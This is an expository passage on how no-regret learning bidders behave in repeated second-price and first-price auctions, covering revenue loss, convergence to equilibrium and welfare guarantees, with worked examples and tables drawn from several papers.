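To illustrate how this happens, the table shows what different bids earn on average in the first round, when both bidders are equally likely to choose any bid open to them. It ignores ties.

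| Bid | High bidder (value 1) | Low bidder (value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.75 | not allowed |

Both bidders start to learn that higher bids are better, but the high bidder has much stronger evidence. Bidding above 0.5 earns the high bidder 0.75 more per round than bidding 0, while the truthful bid earns the low bidder only 0.125 more than bidding 0. Suppose these averages held for 200 rounds and both bidders had a learning rate of 0.02. The high bidder would then bid 0 only 5% as often as any particular bid above 0.5, while the low bidder would still bid 0 about 61% as often as 0.5.

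The averages change because the high bidder makes fewer and fewer bids of 0.5 or less. The low bidder therefore has fewer chances to learn that 0.5 is better than 0.2, since it can learn this only in rounds when the high bidder bids between 0.2 and 0.5.

The high bidder keeps getting evidence against bids below 0.50. The low bidder's truthful bid, 0.50, always does at least as well as any other, so it never loses weight relative to the rest. If bids are in whole cents, the low bidder therefore bids 0.50 with a probability of at least 1 in 51 in every round. Each time this happens, the high bidder's bids below 0.50 fall further behind the bids that win. Their probability shrinks geometrically, so the expected number of such bids is finite even if the auction is repeated forever. All bids above 0.50 earn the same amount in every round, so their weights stay equal, which is why the high bidder's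 distribution ends up uniform.

After the high bidder's last low bid, every bid earns the low bidder zero, so their weights stop changing. The weights still reflect the few early rounds in which higher bids earned more. If the low bidder's bids were uniform between 0 and 0.5, the average price would be 0.25, so those early rounds raised it by only about 0.02. Running the auction for longer doesn't raise the price, because the low bidder learns nothing more. For any starting weights that give every bid a positive probability, the high bidder still ends up always winning and paying less than w on average.

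The price also depends on how far apart the values are. If the high bidder's value is much larger than w, only a small share of their initial bids fall below w, so the low bidder learns even less and the average price is close to w/2. The seller therefore earns less when the winner values the item more. This gives users a reason to exaggerate their value to their own bidding program.

Kolumbus and Nisan find a similar pattern in a simulated auction for two advertising slots, in which each bidder's price depends on the next-highest bid. The two bidders' bid ranges overlap slightly around 0.4, but their bids are correlated, so the bidder with the higher value still nearly always gets the better slot.

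With more bidders, the revenue loss is probably smaller. If nine losing bidders each valued the item at 0.5 and spread their bids evenly up to that value, the highest of the nine bids would average 0.45. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a smaller loss in practice, both because there are more bidders and because their values vary between auctions, but they say it is far from clear that the loss is small.

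### New values every round

By contrast, *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) shows that mean-based bidders learn to bid truthfully in a second-price auction when they draw new values every round. This result applies to the bids in each round, not just to their time-average.

They assume that values and bids lie on the grid 1/H, 2/H, …, 1, and that each of the n bidders draws their value independently of the others and of earlier rounds. Every grid point must have a probability of at least τ of being the highest value among a bidder's rivals. All bidders explore for the first T₀ rounds by bidding at random, regardless of their values. After that, each follows a mean-based rule that compares bids separately for each possible value. The rule's threshold in round t is δₜt, where δₜ shrinks to zero and is never more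 than τ/(8nH) after the exploration phase. Bidders may bid above their values and may receive any form of feedback, as long as their rule is mean-based.

In any round after the exploration phase, a bidder then bids truthfully with probability at least

1 − Hδₜ − 4·exp(−τ²T₀/(32n²H²)).

The proof tracks the truthful bid's lead in total profit over each false bid through three stages. During the exploration phase, the highest rival bid sometimes equals the false bid. A false bid below the bidder's value may then lose the tie, while the truthful bid would win at a profit of at least 1/H. A false bid above the value may win the tie at a loss of at least 1/H, while the truthful bid would earn zero. Such a difference occurs with probability at least τ/n, so the truthful bid's lead grows by at least τ/(nH) per round on average.

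Once this lead passes the mean-based threshold, bidders bid truthfully in most rounds. Their bids vary with their values, so the highest rival bid still sometimes lands on each grid point. The lead therefore keeps growing at no less than half the guaranteed rate.

The last step is to show that the lead stays above the threshold, which rises over time. A truthful bid never does worse than a false one, so its lead never shrinks. Feng and colleagues divide the remaining rounds into blocks, each at least as long as all earlier rounds combined. They show that the lead at the start of each block is large enough to stay above the threshold until the block ends, and that by then it has very probably grown enough for the next block.

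New values restore a positive margin on average, although many individual false bids still don't lower the bidder's payoff. But this margin can be very small, so the guarantee requires an extremely long exploration phase. With two bidders and ten equally likely values, the last term in the formula falls to 1% only after about 7.7 million rounds of random bidding. With three bidders, this takes about 1.7 billion rounds, because the highest rival value is the lowest possible one only if both rivals have it.

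Bidders learn much faster in the experiments by Feng and colleagues. Two simulated bidders with ten possible values learn to bid truthfully in the second-price auction using ε-greedy, a rule that makes the best bid so far in most rounds and a random bid in the rest. Bidders with 100 possible values also learn to bid truthfully using deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how much each bid will earn.

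The theorem extends to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a truthful auction for several items in which each winner pays the value that the others lose because of the winner's presence. Suppose two advertising slots have click rates of 1 and 0.5, and three bidders bid 1, 0.6 and 0.4 per click. Without the highest bidder, the second would move up a slot and gain 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the third would get the lower slot and gain 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The highest bidder therefore pays 0.5. Likewise, the second pays 0.2. The guarantee requires the click rates of neighbouring slots to differ by at least some ρ, since a false bid barely lowers the bidder's payoff if it only moves them to a nearly identical slot. To give the same failure term, the exploration phase has to be four times as long when ρ is 0.5 as when ρ is 1.

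Feng and colleagues also prove a result for first-price auctions, but only for two bidders whose values are uniform on the grid. After a long enough exploration phase, both bidders play the Bayesian Nash equilibrium with high probability, bidding half their value rounded up to the grid. The proof is harder because bidding half one's value is not a dominant strategy. It is the best response both to random bids and to a rival who already bids half their value, but its advantage over other bids could shrink while the rival is still learning. The bound is also much weaker. With ten possible values, it guarantees nothing until the exploration phase has lasted about 1.3 billion rounds, and its failure term grows slowly with the number of rounds. In the simulations, bidders reach this equilibrium far sooner.

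### Is it the exploration phase or the new values?

The two theorems differ in whether values are fixed and whether there is an exploration phase. In later work, Kolumbus and Nisan emphasise the exploration phase as the explanation, while Aggarwal and colleagues emphasise the new values. Either can be enough, because both give the low bidder more evidence.

A long enough exploration phase works even with fixed values. Suppose the bidders with values 1 and 0.5 have to bid at random for 2,000 rounds. The low bidder's truthful bid would then have earned about 250 more in total utility than a bid of 0. At a learning rate of 0.02, the weight on 0 would be exp(−5), or less than 1%, of the weight on the truthful bid. A bid of 0.4 is harder to rule out because it earns only 0.005 less per round than the truthful bid, so it would take about 50,000 rounds to fall as far behind. Once the high bidder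 starts to win every round, the low bidder's weights stop changing, as before, but they are now largest for bids near 0.5.

Bidders whose values are redrawn each round can also learn to bid truthfully without an exploration phase, at least if they use multiplicative weights with equal starting weights. Suppose two bidders each have ten equally likely values, and one with value 0.5 considers bidding 0.4. The rival has value 0.4 in a tenth of the rounds, and then bids 0.4 with probability at least one tenth, because the truthful bid never loses weight relative to the others. The bidder would therefore face a bid of exactly 0.4 in at least 1% of rounds. Bidding 0.5 would win all of these at a profit of 0.1, while bidding 0.4 would win only half. The truthful bid's lead in total profit therefore keeps growing, by at least 0.0005 per round on average. The same argument works for any other false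 bid. Mean-based rules in general need not give the truthful bid this much weight at the start, so the exploration phase still matters for the broader theorem by Feng and colleagues.

Kolumbus and Nisan's model may fit an advertiser whose value and competitors stay the same for a week, while Feng and colleagues' model is a closer fit for one whose competition changes with every search.

### When the runner-up learns faster

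Aggarwal and colleagues show that, with fixed values, the same problem can occur in every truthful auction that is deterministic, meaning that it does not use chance to choose the winner. If such an auction never pays bidders, truthfulness requires the winner to pay the lowest bid that would still have won. As in a second-price auction, the loser pays nothing and earns nothing, and so has no evidence about which losing bid is best.

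Their theorems concern two bidders who use multiplicative weights and never bid above their values. The "winner" is the bidder who would win if both bid truthfully, and the "runner-up" is the other. Kolumbus and Nisan implicitly gave both the same learning rate. Aggarwal and colleagues allow the rates to differ and find that the outcome depends on the ratio of the runner-up's rate, η_R, to the winner's rate, η_W, as the number of rounds T grows.

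If the ratio stays bounded and the winner makes a profit under truthful bidding, then with probability at least 99% the runner-up keeps making every possible bid up to their value. Their average bid stays below their value forever. If the ratio grows without limit, the runner-up learns to bid truthfully in second-price auctions and many other deterministic auctions. In both cases, the winner's bids end up between the price and their own value.

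The reason is that the winner takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/η_W to stop making losing bids. The runner-up's truthful bid gains a limited amount in each of these rounds and almost nothing afterwards. Its final lead over a lower bid is therefore c/η_W, where c is at most some constant that depends on the grid and the winner's profit. Under multiplicative weights, the weight of the lower bid relative to the truthful one is then

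exp(−c·η_R/η_W).

Suppose c is 0.6 for a bid of 0 and 0.05 for a bid of 0.4. If both bidders learn at the same rate, these bids have relative weights of 0.55 and 0.95. If the runner-up learns ten times as fast and c stays the same, the weights fall to about 0.002 and 0.61. The runner-up then almost never bids 0 but still often bids 0.4. No fixed ratio of learning rates reduces these weights to zero, which is why the theorem requires the ratio to grow without limit.

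This can happen very slowly. If the winner's learning rate is T^(−0.5) and the runner-up's is T^(−0.4), both have vanishing average regret, and the ratio of the runner-up's rate to the winner's grows as T^0.1. That ratio is only about four when T is a million and ten when T is ten billion.

Sellers also cannot count on the runner-up being the faster learner. Aggarwal and colleagues note that if bidders set their learning rates before drawing their values from the same distribution, the runner-up fails to become truthful with probability at least one half. The runner-up has little reason to choose a faster rate, since they lose almost every round anyway and the seller gets the higher price.

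### Why a reserve price does not restore the revenue

A seller could respond to low prices by setting a reserve. By Myerson's theorem, the right reserve maximises revenue when bidders are rational, but Aggarwal and colleagues prove that this fails for learners. They consider two bidders who each draw a value uniformly from the grid and keep it for all T rounds. For every reserve below the top two grid points, expected revenue falls short of what truthful bidders would pay by an amount that does not vanish as T grows.

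A reserve sets a minimum price, but it doesn't give the runner-up a reason to bid higher. When both bidders' values exceed the reserve and both bid truthfully, the winner pays the runner-up's value. A learning runner-up often bids below its value, so the winner pays the higher of that bid and the reserve.

The loss is easy to estimate if the runner-up's bids are roughly uniform between 0 and the runner-up's value. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best reserve price for truthful bidders is 0.5.

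| Reserve | Revenue with truthful bidders | Revenue with learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The reserve recovers most of the loss in this example. When only one bidder's value exceeds 0.5, which happens half the time, the price is 0.5 whether or not the other bidder is truthful. When both values exceed 0.5, the average price is about 0.53, instead of 0.67 with truthful bidding. A higher reserve would raise the price in some of these cases, but it would also leave the item unsold more often. Aggarwal and colleagues instead recover the revenue by adding a little randomness to the auction.

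### Conditions and outcomes

The table summarises the results for second-price auctions and their multi-slot VCG version. In every case listed, the allocation is efficient in nearly all rounds once the bidders have learned, so when they don't learn to bid their true values, the seller loses revenue but there is almost no loss of welfare.

| Auction and values | Learners | Losing bids | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
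| Second-price, fixed values | Two multiplicative-weights bidders with a bounded ratio of learning rates | Spread from 0 up to the bidder's value | Below the second-highest value |
| Second-price, fixed values | Two multiplicative-weights bidders, with the runner-up faster by a factor that grows without limit | Truthful | Second-highest value |
| Second-price, new values every round | Mean-based bidders after a long exploration phase | Truthful | Second-highest value |
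| Multi-slot VCG, new values every round | Mean-based bidders after a long exploration phase | Truthful | Same as with truthful bidders |

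## Do no-regret bidders reach the efficient outcome in a first-price auction?

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid and so has a reason to lower it when the competition is weak. This gives the losing bidder evidence that a higher bid would be profitable, which they lacked in the second-price auction. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5, and the low-value bidder often bids around 0.2. The high-value bidder learns that 0.3 usually wins and costs less than 0.51. The low-value bidder can then win at a profit by bidding 0.31, and so learns to bid higher. In simulations by Kolumbus and Nisan, two multiplicative-weights bidders with these values drive the price to about 0.5, compared with an average of about 0.27 in the second-price auction.

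Proving that learners always reach the efficient outcome is much harder, because some coarse correlated equilibria of the first-price auction have low prices and sometimes give the item to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

### The benchmark when values are known

When values are fixed and known, the natural prediction is the second-price outcome, where the bidder with the highest value wins and pays the second-highest value. Suppose the values are 1 and 0.5. The loser would outbid any price below 0.5, and the winner would lower their bid if the price were clearly above 0.5, unless the loser was bidding more than their own value.

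Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, also consider bidders who may bid above their values. With values 1 and 2, for every price from 1 to 2 there is an equilibrium in which both bidders bid that price and the bidder with value 2 wins the tie. All of these equilibria are efficient, and revenue is at least the second-highest value. Every Nash equilibrium in which bidders randomise has the same outcome as one of these.

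If bids must lie on a grid, the price can be slightly below the second-highest value. Suppose two bidders both value the item at 10 steps of the grid and both bid 8. Each wins half the time at a profit of 2, for an average of 1. Bidding 9 would win every time at a profit of 1, so neither gains by raising their bid. Both bidding 9 is also an equilibrium. Theorems about grids therefore usually allow revenue to fall a few steps short of the second-highest value, or a few cents if bids are in whole cents.

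### Bidders without swap regret

Feldman and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction has the same outcome as some mixture of these pure equilibria. The bidder with the highest value always wins, and revenue is at least the second-highest value v₂, even if bidders are allowed to overbid.

To see why, suppose the winning bid were sometimes below v₂. One of the two bidders with the highest values wins at most half of the rounds in which the winning bid lies in a narrow band just above the lowest price that ever occurs. That bidder values the item at v₂ or more, and could replace every bid up to the top of the band with a bid slightly above the band. They would then win all of these rounds, making a new profit in at least half of them and paying only slightly more in the rest. The price therefore cannot fall below v₂. A bidder with a lower value cannot profit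 from winning at v₂ or more, and if one won at exactly v₂, the bidder with the highest value would gain by bidding a little more.

Bidders with vanishing swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium, so they also approach this outcome. After any finite number of rounds, however, their play is only approximately a correlated equilibrium, and the argument above does not show how much revenue that costs. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, work this out for bids between 0 and 1 on a grid of k steps. In any ε-approximate correlated equilibrium, they show, average revenue is at least

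v₂ − 3/k − 2εk².

The proof adds up what the top two bidders would gain from every possible switch from one bid to a higher one of at most v₂ − 2/k. Each bidder has at most k² such switches, and none gains more than ε on average, so the switches of both bidders together gain at most 2εk² on average. But in a round with winning bid r, the same switches would gain at least v₂ − 3/k − r in total, whatever the other bids are. Averaging over all rounds gives the bound.

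For example, suppose k is 10, both bidders have value 1, and they bid 0.5 and 0.3. The winner would lose 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by switching to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The loser would gain 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 from the same three bids, and 0.25 from tying at 0.5. Their combined net gain is 0.55, which is above the required 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The loser's gains always exceed the winner's losses while the price is far below v₂.

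The best no-swap-regret rules have average swap regret of order √(k/T) after T rounds, so bidders need on the order of k⁵/δ² rounds to reduce the last term of the bound to a target δ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is about ten million rounds with ten steps and a target of 0.1. With 100 steps and a target of 0.01, it is about 10¹⁴ rounds, which would take about 3,000 years at one auction per millisecond. This is still a great improvement on earlier arguments, which would give a number of rounds that grows faster than any fixed power of k.

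The true time is probably much shorter. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments with ten steps, revenue comes within 0.1 of v₂ far sooner than the bound guarantees. They conjecture that the loss from approximation is of order ε rather than εk², which would reduce the bound from 10¹⁴ rounds to about a million. The loss cannot be of smaller order in general, because they also construct an approximate equilibrium that loses an amount of order ε.

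### How bad coarse correlated equilibria can be

Outcomes can be much worse without a limit on swap regret. Feldman and colleagues show that revenue in a coarse correlated equilibrium can be as low as 1 − 2/e (about 26%) of the second-highest value.

In their example, two bidders both value the item at 1. They always make the same bid x, and each wins half the time. The bid is 0 in about 37% of rounds and otherwise varies up to about 0.63, in such a way that the probability of a bid of at most y is

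F(y) = 1/(e(1 − y)).

A bidder who switched to a fixed bid just above y would win with probability F(y) and earn 1 − y each time, for an average payoff of (1 − y)·F(y) = 1/e, or about 0.37, for every y in the range. Each bidder already earns this much, because the average price is about 0.26 and the two share the remaining 0.74 equally, so neither gains by switching. The earlier four-pair example is a rougher version of the same pattern.

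Revenue cannot be any lower, because bidders would switch if low prices were more common. If a bidder with value 1 earns α, the probability of a price below y can be at most α/(1 − y), since otherwise a fixed bid of y would earn more. In the example, low prices are as common as this limit allows.

The worst case for revenue is much better with more bidders. When n bidders have the same value, the lowest possible revenue is 1 − n/eⁿ⁻¹ of that value, which is about 59% for three bidders, 80% for four and 91% for five. The worst case also improves when one bidder's value is far above the others', with revenue approaching v₂ as the gap grows.

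Coarse correlated equilibria can also give the item to the wrong bidder. If nobody bids above their value, welfare can fall to about 81% of the maximum, but no lower. In the worst case, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at about 0.73, and the two again always make equal bids. The bidder with the higher value could win every round by bidding just above 0.73, for a profit of about 0.27 per round, but already earns that much on average by winning about 32% of the rounds at an average price of only 0.14. The other bidder wins the remaining 68%, at an average price of about 0.53. If bidders may bid above their values, welfare can fall further, to 63% of the maximum.

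Both examples require the bidders to change their bids together in a precise pattern. Some no-regret algorithms, such as the scheduled programs described earlier, can do this, but nothing in the design of ordinary learning rules makes them do it.

### Mean-based learners, if they settle

For two mean-based no-regret learners, Kolumbus and Nisan rule out these bad outcomes if the time-average of play converges. The bidder with the higher value then wins nearly all rounds and pays the second-highest value on average, to within a few steps of the bid grid.

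This follows from their result that mean-based learners can only converge to a co-undominated equilibrium, one that contains no weakly dominated bids. Suppose values and bids are measured in grid steps and the lowest bid each bidder still uses is c. Then c wins only when the rival also bids c, and then only half the time. In those rounds, a bidder with value v earns (v − c)/2 by bidding c and would earn v − c − 1 by bidding c + 1, which is more whenever c is below v − 2. Against higher rival bids, c earns nothing, so c + 1 does at least as well. A mean-based learner would therefore have abandoned c unless c is at least v − 2.

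If the two bidders' lowest bids differ, the lower one never wins. The bidder who makes it would do better by matching the rival's lowest bid, unless that bid is at or above their own value. In both cases, the price is no more than two steps below v₂.

Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the convergence condition is unnecessary, at least for multiplicative weights, and their simulations reach the second-price outcome. When both bidders' values are 1, though, convergence is very slow, perhaps the slowest in any of their simulations.

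### The number of bidders with the highest value

Deng and colleagues remove the convergence condition in some cases. They consider any number of bidders with fixed values, all using mean-based rules, and require every bid to be at least one step below the bidder's value. Their results depend on how many bidders share the highest value v.

| Bidders with the highest value | Their bids in nearly all rounds | Do their bid probabilities converge to an equilibrium? |
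|---|---|---|
| Three or more | All v − 1 | Yes |
| Two | Both v − 1 or both v − 2 | Yes at v − 1, not always at v − 2 |
| One | Not necessarily part of a Nash equilibrium | Not always |

The positive results hold with probability 1. Ipsen and Skoulakis write that the condition for convergence is at most two bidders with the highest value, but the theorems require at least two.

The proof eliminates bids one at a time from the bottom. Suppose two bidders have value 10. When the rival bids 0, a bid of 0 earns 5 on average and a bid of 1 earns 9. When the rival bids 1, a bid of 0 earns nothing and a bid of 1 earns 4.5. Against higher bids, both earn nothing. Both bidders therefore learn to avoid bidding 0. Once bids of 0 are rare, a bid of 1 earns less than a bid of 2 for the same reason, and the process repeats until the bidders have learned to avoid every bid below 8.

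With two bidders, elimination can stop there, because bidding 8 or 9 earns 1 against a rival bid of 8. With three bidders, a three-way tie at 8 earns each only 2/3, while bidding 9 still earns 1, so the bidders also learn to avoid 8. A third bidder whose value is one step below the highest also forces the top two to bid v − 1.

The proof is difficult because mean-based learners still make eliminated bids with a small probability, which could allow another low bid to recover. Deng and colleagues divide time into increasingly long periods and show that each bid is very likely to have become rare by the end of its period. They don't need the exploration phase that Feng and colleagues used for second-price auctions. Their bound on the time required grows exponentially with v, but their simulations converge much faster.

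When two bidders share the highest value, the learning rule can determine the price. In 1,000 simulations with two bidders of value 4, multiplicative weights always led to bids of 3. The ε-greedy rule, which sometimes bids at random, led to bids of 2 in 868 runs and 3 in the other 132.

### When one bidder has the highest value

The remaining case, a single bidder with the highest value, is probably the most common in practice. Deng and colleagues give an example in which the bids never settle. Three bidders with values 10, 7 and 7 follow the leader, meaning that each always makes the bid that would have earned them the most so far. With a suitable rule for ties, their bids repeat the cycle (7, 6, 1), (7, 1, 6), (7, 1, 1). The last combination is not a Nash equilibrium, because the winner could have won by bidding 2 instead of 7.

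But this example produces the second-price outcome, since the bidder with value 10 wins every round and pays 7. Failure to converge to a Nash equilibrium therefore need not lower welfare or revenue. Following the leader is not a no-regret rule in general, so the example does not show what mean-based no-regret bidders do.

In simulations with values 8 and 6, multiplicative-weights bidders show a similar pattern. The high bidder's bids appear to settle at 6, while the low bidder's keep changing. With ε-greedy, both bidders keep changing their bids. The high bidder mostly bids 6 but occasionally explores, and the low bidder's best response to this exploration is to bid 3. The high bidder then lowers their bid to 5, the low bidder raises theirs to 5, and the high bidder returns to 6.

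### Online gradient ascent

In June 2026, Ahunbay and colleagues proved convergence to the second-price outcome for greedy online gradient ascent without any condition on ties. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two highest values, in grid steps, with every bid at least one step below the bidder's value. Suppose the bidders with these values both use online gradient ascent, with step sizes that never increase and make average regret vanish. The other bidders may behave in any way. Then, in the limit:

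- average welfare is at least v₁ − 2
- average revenue is at least v₂ − 2
- if v₁ exceeds v₂ by more than two steps, average welfare converges to v₁ and average revenue to v₂.

The main step is to show that the bidder with the highest value almost always bids v₂ − 2, v₂ − 1 or v₂, which gives the revenue bound. If v₁ is at least two steps above v₂, this bidder almost always bids v₂ and wins. Otherwise, anyone who wins has bid at least v₂ − 2, so their value is at least v₂ − 1, which is at least v₁ − 2.

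The two-step allowance is necessary in general, since two bidders who share the highest value can both bid v₁ − 2 in equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that each gradient step uses the expected payoff of every bid against the rivals' current bid probabilities, but a real bidder would normally see only the bids that rivals made.

### How the proof eliminates low bids

The elimination argument for mean-based learners does not work here, because greedy gradient ascent does not rank bids by their total past payoffs. Ahunbay and colleagues instead use a potential function, which is a single number calculated from the top two bidders' current bid probabilities. They choose it so that each gradient step raises it by at least the step size times the probability that the high bidder makes the lowest bid, apart from a small error. Since the function has a fixed range, it cannot keep rising, and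 so the high bidder cannot keep making the lowest bid. With a constant step size η, the average probability of this bid over T rounds is at most

C/(ηT) + Cη

for some constant C. Setting η = 1/√T makes this 2C/√T, which vanishes as T grows.

A suitable function is hard to find. Ahunbay and colleagues show that one natural candidate, the expected second-highest bid, sometimes falls, though it should rise as the bidders compete. In their example, the values are 5 and 3, and one gradient step with η = 0.01 lowers the expected second-highest bid from 0.14 to 0.1393. The bidders' total possible gain from changing strategy also fails as a candidate, because it sometimes grows as they learn instead of shrinking.

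Ahunbay and Bichler had already used quadratic potential functions to prove convergence when at least three bidders share the highest value. These functions measure the effect of moving probability from low bids evenly to all higher ones. With two bidders, such a move may gain nothing. If both have value 10 and bid 0, the tie earns each of them 5 on average, and a bidder who instead spreads bids evenly from 1 to 9 also earns 5 on average. A three-way tie would earn each bidder only 3.33, so the same move would be profitable.

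The new proof also uses cubic functions, which can move extra probability to the bid just above the lowest. In the example, that bid is 1 and earns 9, so the move becomes profitable for two bidders as well.

After eliminating the high bidder's lowest bid, the proof treats the remaining bids as a smaller auction and finds a new function for the next one. The eliminated bids still have a small probability, which could upset the later steps. To prevent this, Ahunbay and colleagues add all the functions together and give the earlier ones enough weight. These weights multiply from one bid to the next, so the constant C grows exponentially with v₂. If v₂ is 100 cents, the theorem gives little useful information about how long convergence takes. They think a better choice of weights might give a polynomial bound.

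No one knows whether a similar proof works for multiplicative weights, the most widely studied bidding rule. It reaches the second-price outcome in simulations, but it has no general guarantee of doing so when a single bidder has the highest value.

### New values every round

If bidders draw new values every round, they don't know each other's current values, so the benchmark becomes the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. When all bidders draw from the same distribution, the standard equilibrium is efficient because the bidder with the highest value bids the most and wins. Average revenue then equals the average second-highest value. When their distributions differ, even the equilibrium can be inefficient, as in the earlier example of a weaker and a stronger bidder.

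No-regret bidders approach the set of Bayesian coarse correlated equilibria, so they must reach the benchmark if it is the only member of that set. Ahunbay and colleagues, drawing on work by Ahunbay and Bichler among others, report that these equilibria are guaranteed to be close to the Nash equilibrium only when the distributions of values are concave, which roughly means that high values are never more likely than low ones. They call this condition restrictive. The uniform distribution just meets it, but many others do not.

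The worst-case example of Feldman and colleagues can be adapted to show what may go wrong without it. Suppose two bidders each have value 0 or 1 with equal probability. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. A bidder with value 1 bids x, a random number that both bidders share in each round. The probability that x is at most y is about 1.27/(1 − y) − 1, for y between 0 and 0.365. Ignoring ties at zero, a bidder with value 1 earns about 0.635 this way, and no fixed bid earns more. The seller receives only about 0.115 per round, compared with 0.25 in the Nash equilibrium.

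Avoiding swap regret appears to prevent this. Ipsen and Skoulakis simulate no-swap-regret bidders with the same two possible values and find that the bids come very close to the Nash equilibrium. In simulations with two to five bidders, revenue also approaches the average second-highest value. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2011 theorem by Giuseppe Lopomo, Leslie Marx and Peng Sun that is similar to their own result on correlated equilibria and applies to bidders who draw values from the same distribution. Feldman and colleagues leave the case of different distributions open.

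If bidders also hold different beliefs about each other's values, computing an equilibrium can be hard. *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is then PPAD-complete, or as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. Simple learning rules are therefore unlikely to find one quickly in every such auction. But the paper also shows how to compute a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

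## How much welfare is guaranteed when bids never settle?

When bidders in a first-price auction use any no-regret rules, average welfare cannot stay below a fixed share of the maximum, even if the bids never settle. This guarantee is weaker than efficiency, but it holds even where nobody has proved that bidders reach the efficient outcome.

The price of anarchy is the lowest share of the maximum welfare that any equilibrium achieves. It is 1 if every equilibrium is efficient and 0.5 if the worst one achieves half the maximum. Many papers use the inverse, so 0.5 becomes 2. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999 for Nash equilibria. In *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) credit Avrim Blum and colleagues with extending it to no-regret players, under the name "price of total anarchy".

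Tim Roughgarden observed that the guaranteed share of the optimal welfare is often not much lower for no-regret players than at Nash equilibria, because the standard proof for Nash equilibria compares each player's payoff only with the payoff from a fixed alternative. This holds even though coarse correlated equilibria can be much worse than Nash equilibria.

### The half-value bound

Suppose the highest-value bidder in a first-price auction values the item at v, and let p be the winning bid in a given round. If this bidder had instead bid v/2 in every round, they would have earned at least v/2 − p in that round. If v/2 would have won, they would have earned v/2, which is at least v/2 − p. If it would have lost, some rival bid at least v/2, so p was at least v/2 and the payoff of zero is again at least v/2 − p.

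Let p̄ be the average price over T rounds, and let no bidder's total regret exceed R(T). The highest-value bidder then earned, on average, at least

v/2 − p̄ − R(T)/T.

Every other bidder could have bid 0 throughout without losing money, so each earned at least −R(T)/T. When we add up these payoffs for n bidders and include the seller's average revenue, p̄ cancels:

average welfare ≥ v/2 − n·R(T)/T.

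If prices are high, the seller collects a lot of revenue. If they are low, the highest-value bidder could have won cheaply, and so must have earned a lot to have no regret.

If nobody bids above their value, the other bidders cannot lose money, so the welfare guarantee depends only on the highest-value bidder's regret, and the rivals don't have to learn at all. With v = 1 and the earlier regret bound of 0.043 after 10,000 rounds, average welfare is at least 0.457. The highest-value bidder only needs to have no regret about one particular bid. *Algorithms as Mechanisms* (2015) makes the same point for a broader class of mechanisms.

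### From 50% to 63%

Syrgkanis (2012), in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*, gets a better bound with a randomised alternative bid, drawn from between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v with probability density 1/(v − b) at each bid b. Winning with b earns v − b, so the density times the profit is always 1. If the highest rival bid is r, the expected payoff is therefore the length of the interval of winning bids, which is (1 − 1/e)v − r, or zero if r is above the range.

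The bound depends on the lowest possible sum of this payoff and the rival bid. The table compares the two alternatives for v = 1.

| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding 0.5 | Sum | Payoff from the random bid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

A bidder who bids 0.5 pays too much when the rival bids 0 and narrowly loses when the rival bids 0.51. The random bid does equally well in both cases. A bidder with no regret about any fixed bid also has none about a random mixture of bids, since a mixture cannot earn more than the best bid in it. Average welfare is therefore at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum, minus the same regret term.

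For a single item, the exact worst case is already known: 81% of the optimal welfare if nobody overbids and 63% otherwise. This proof has the advantage of also covering mechanisms whose equilibria are too complicated to work out.

### Smooth mechanisms

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, turn the argument into a general condition. A mechanism is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any values, each bidder i has an alternative bid aᵢ*, possibly random, such that

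Σᵢ E[u(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ λ·OPT − μ·Rev(a)

for every combination of bids a. Here OPT is the maximum welfare, Rev(a) is the revenue from the current bids, and a₋ᵢ stands for the rivals' bids. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth by the half-value argument and (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth by the improved one.

The alternative bid can depend on the bidders' values but not on their current bids, because regret compares a bidder's results only with those of fixed bids. If the highest-value bidder could always bid just above the current price, the same calculation would guarantee full efficiency. That argument works for an equilibrium with constant bids, but a learner cannot know the next price when bids keep changing.

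If bidders have no regret, their average payoffs add up to at least λ·OPT − μ·Rev, where Rev is now average revenue. Adding the revenue shows that average welfare is at least λ·OPT + (1 − μ)·Rev. When μ is at most 1, this is at least λ·OPT. When μ is larger, revenue counts against the bound, but it cannot exceed welfare if bidders don't lose money on average, which gives λ/μ. In general, the guaranteed share is

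λ / max(1, μ).

The all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, has no equilibrium with constant bids, but it is (1/2, 1)-smooth. To show this, let the alternative bid for the highest-value bidder, whose value is v, be drawn uniformly between 0 and v, and let everyone else's be 0. The random bid costs v/2 on average. Against a highest rival bid of r, it wins with probability 1 − r/v, so the expected value of winning is v − r. The expected payoff is v/2 − r, so learners achieve at least half the maximum welfare.

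Syrgkanis and Tardos give these parameters for several mechanisms:

| Mechanism | λ | μ | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auctions for one or more items | 1 − 1/e | 1 | 63% |
| All-pay auction | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
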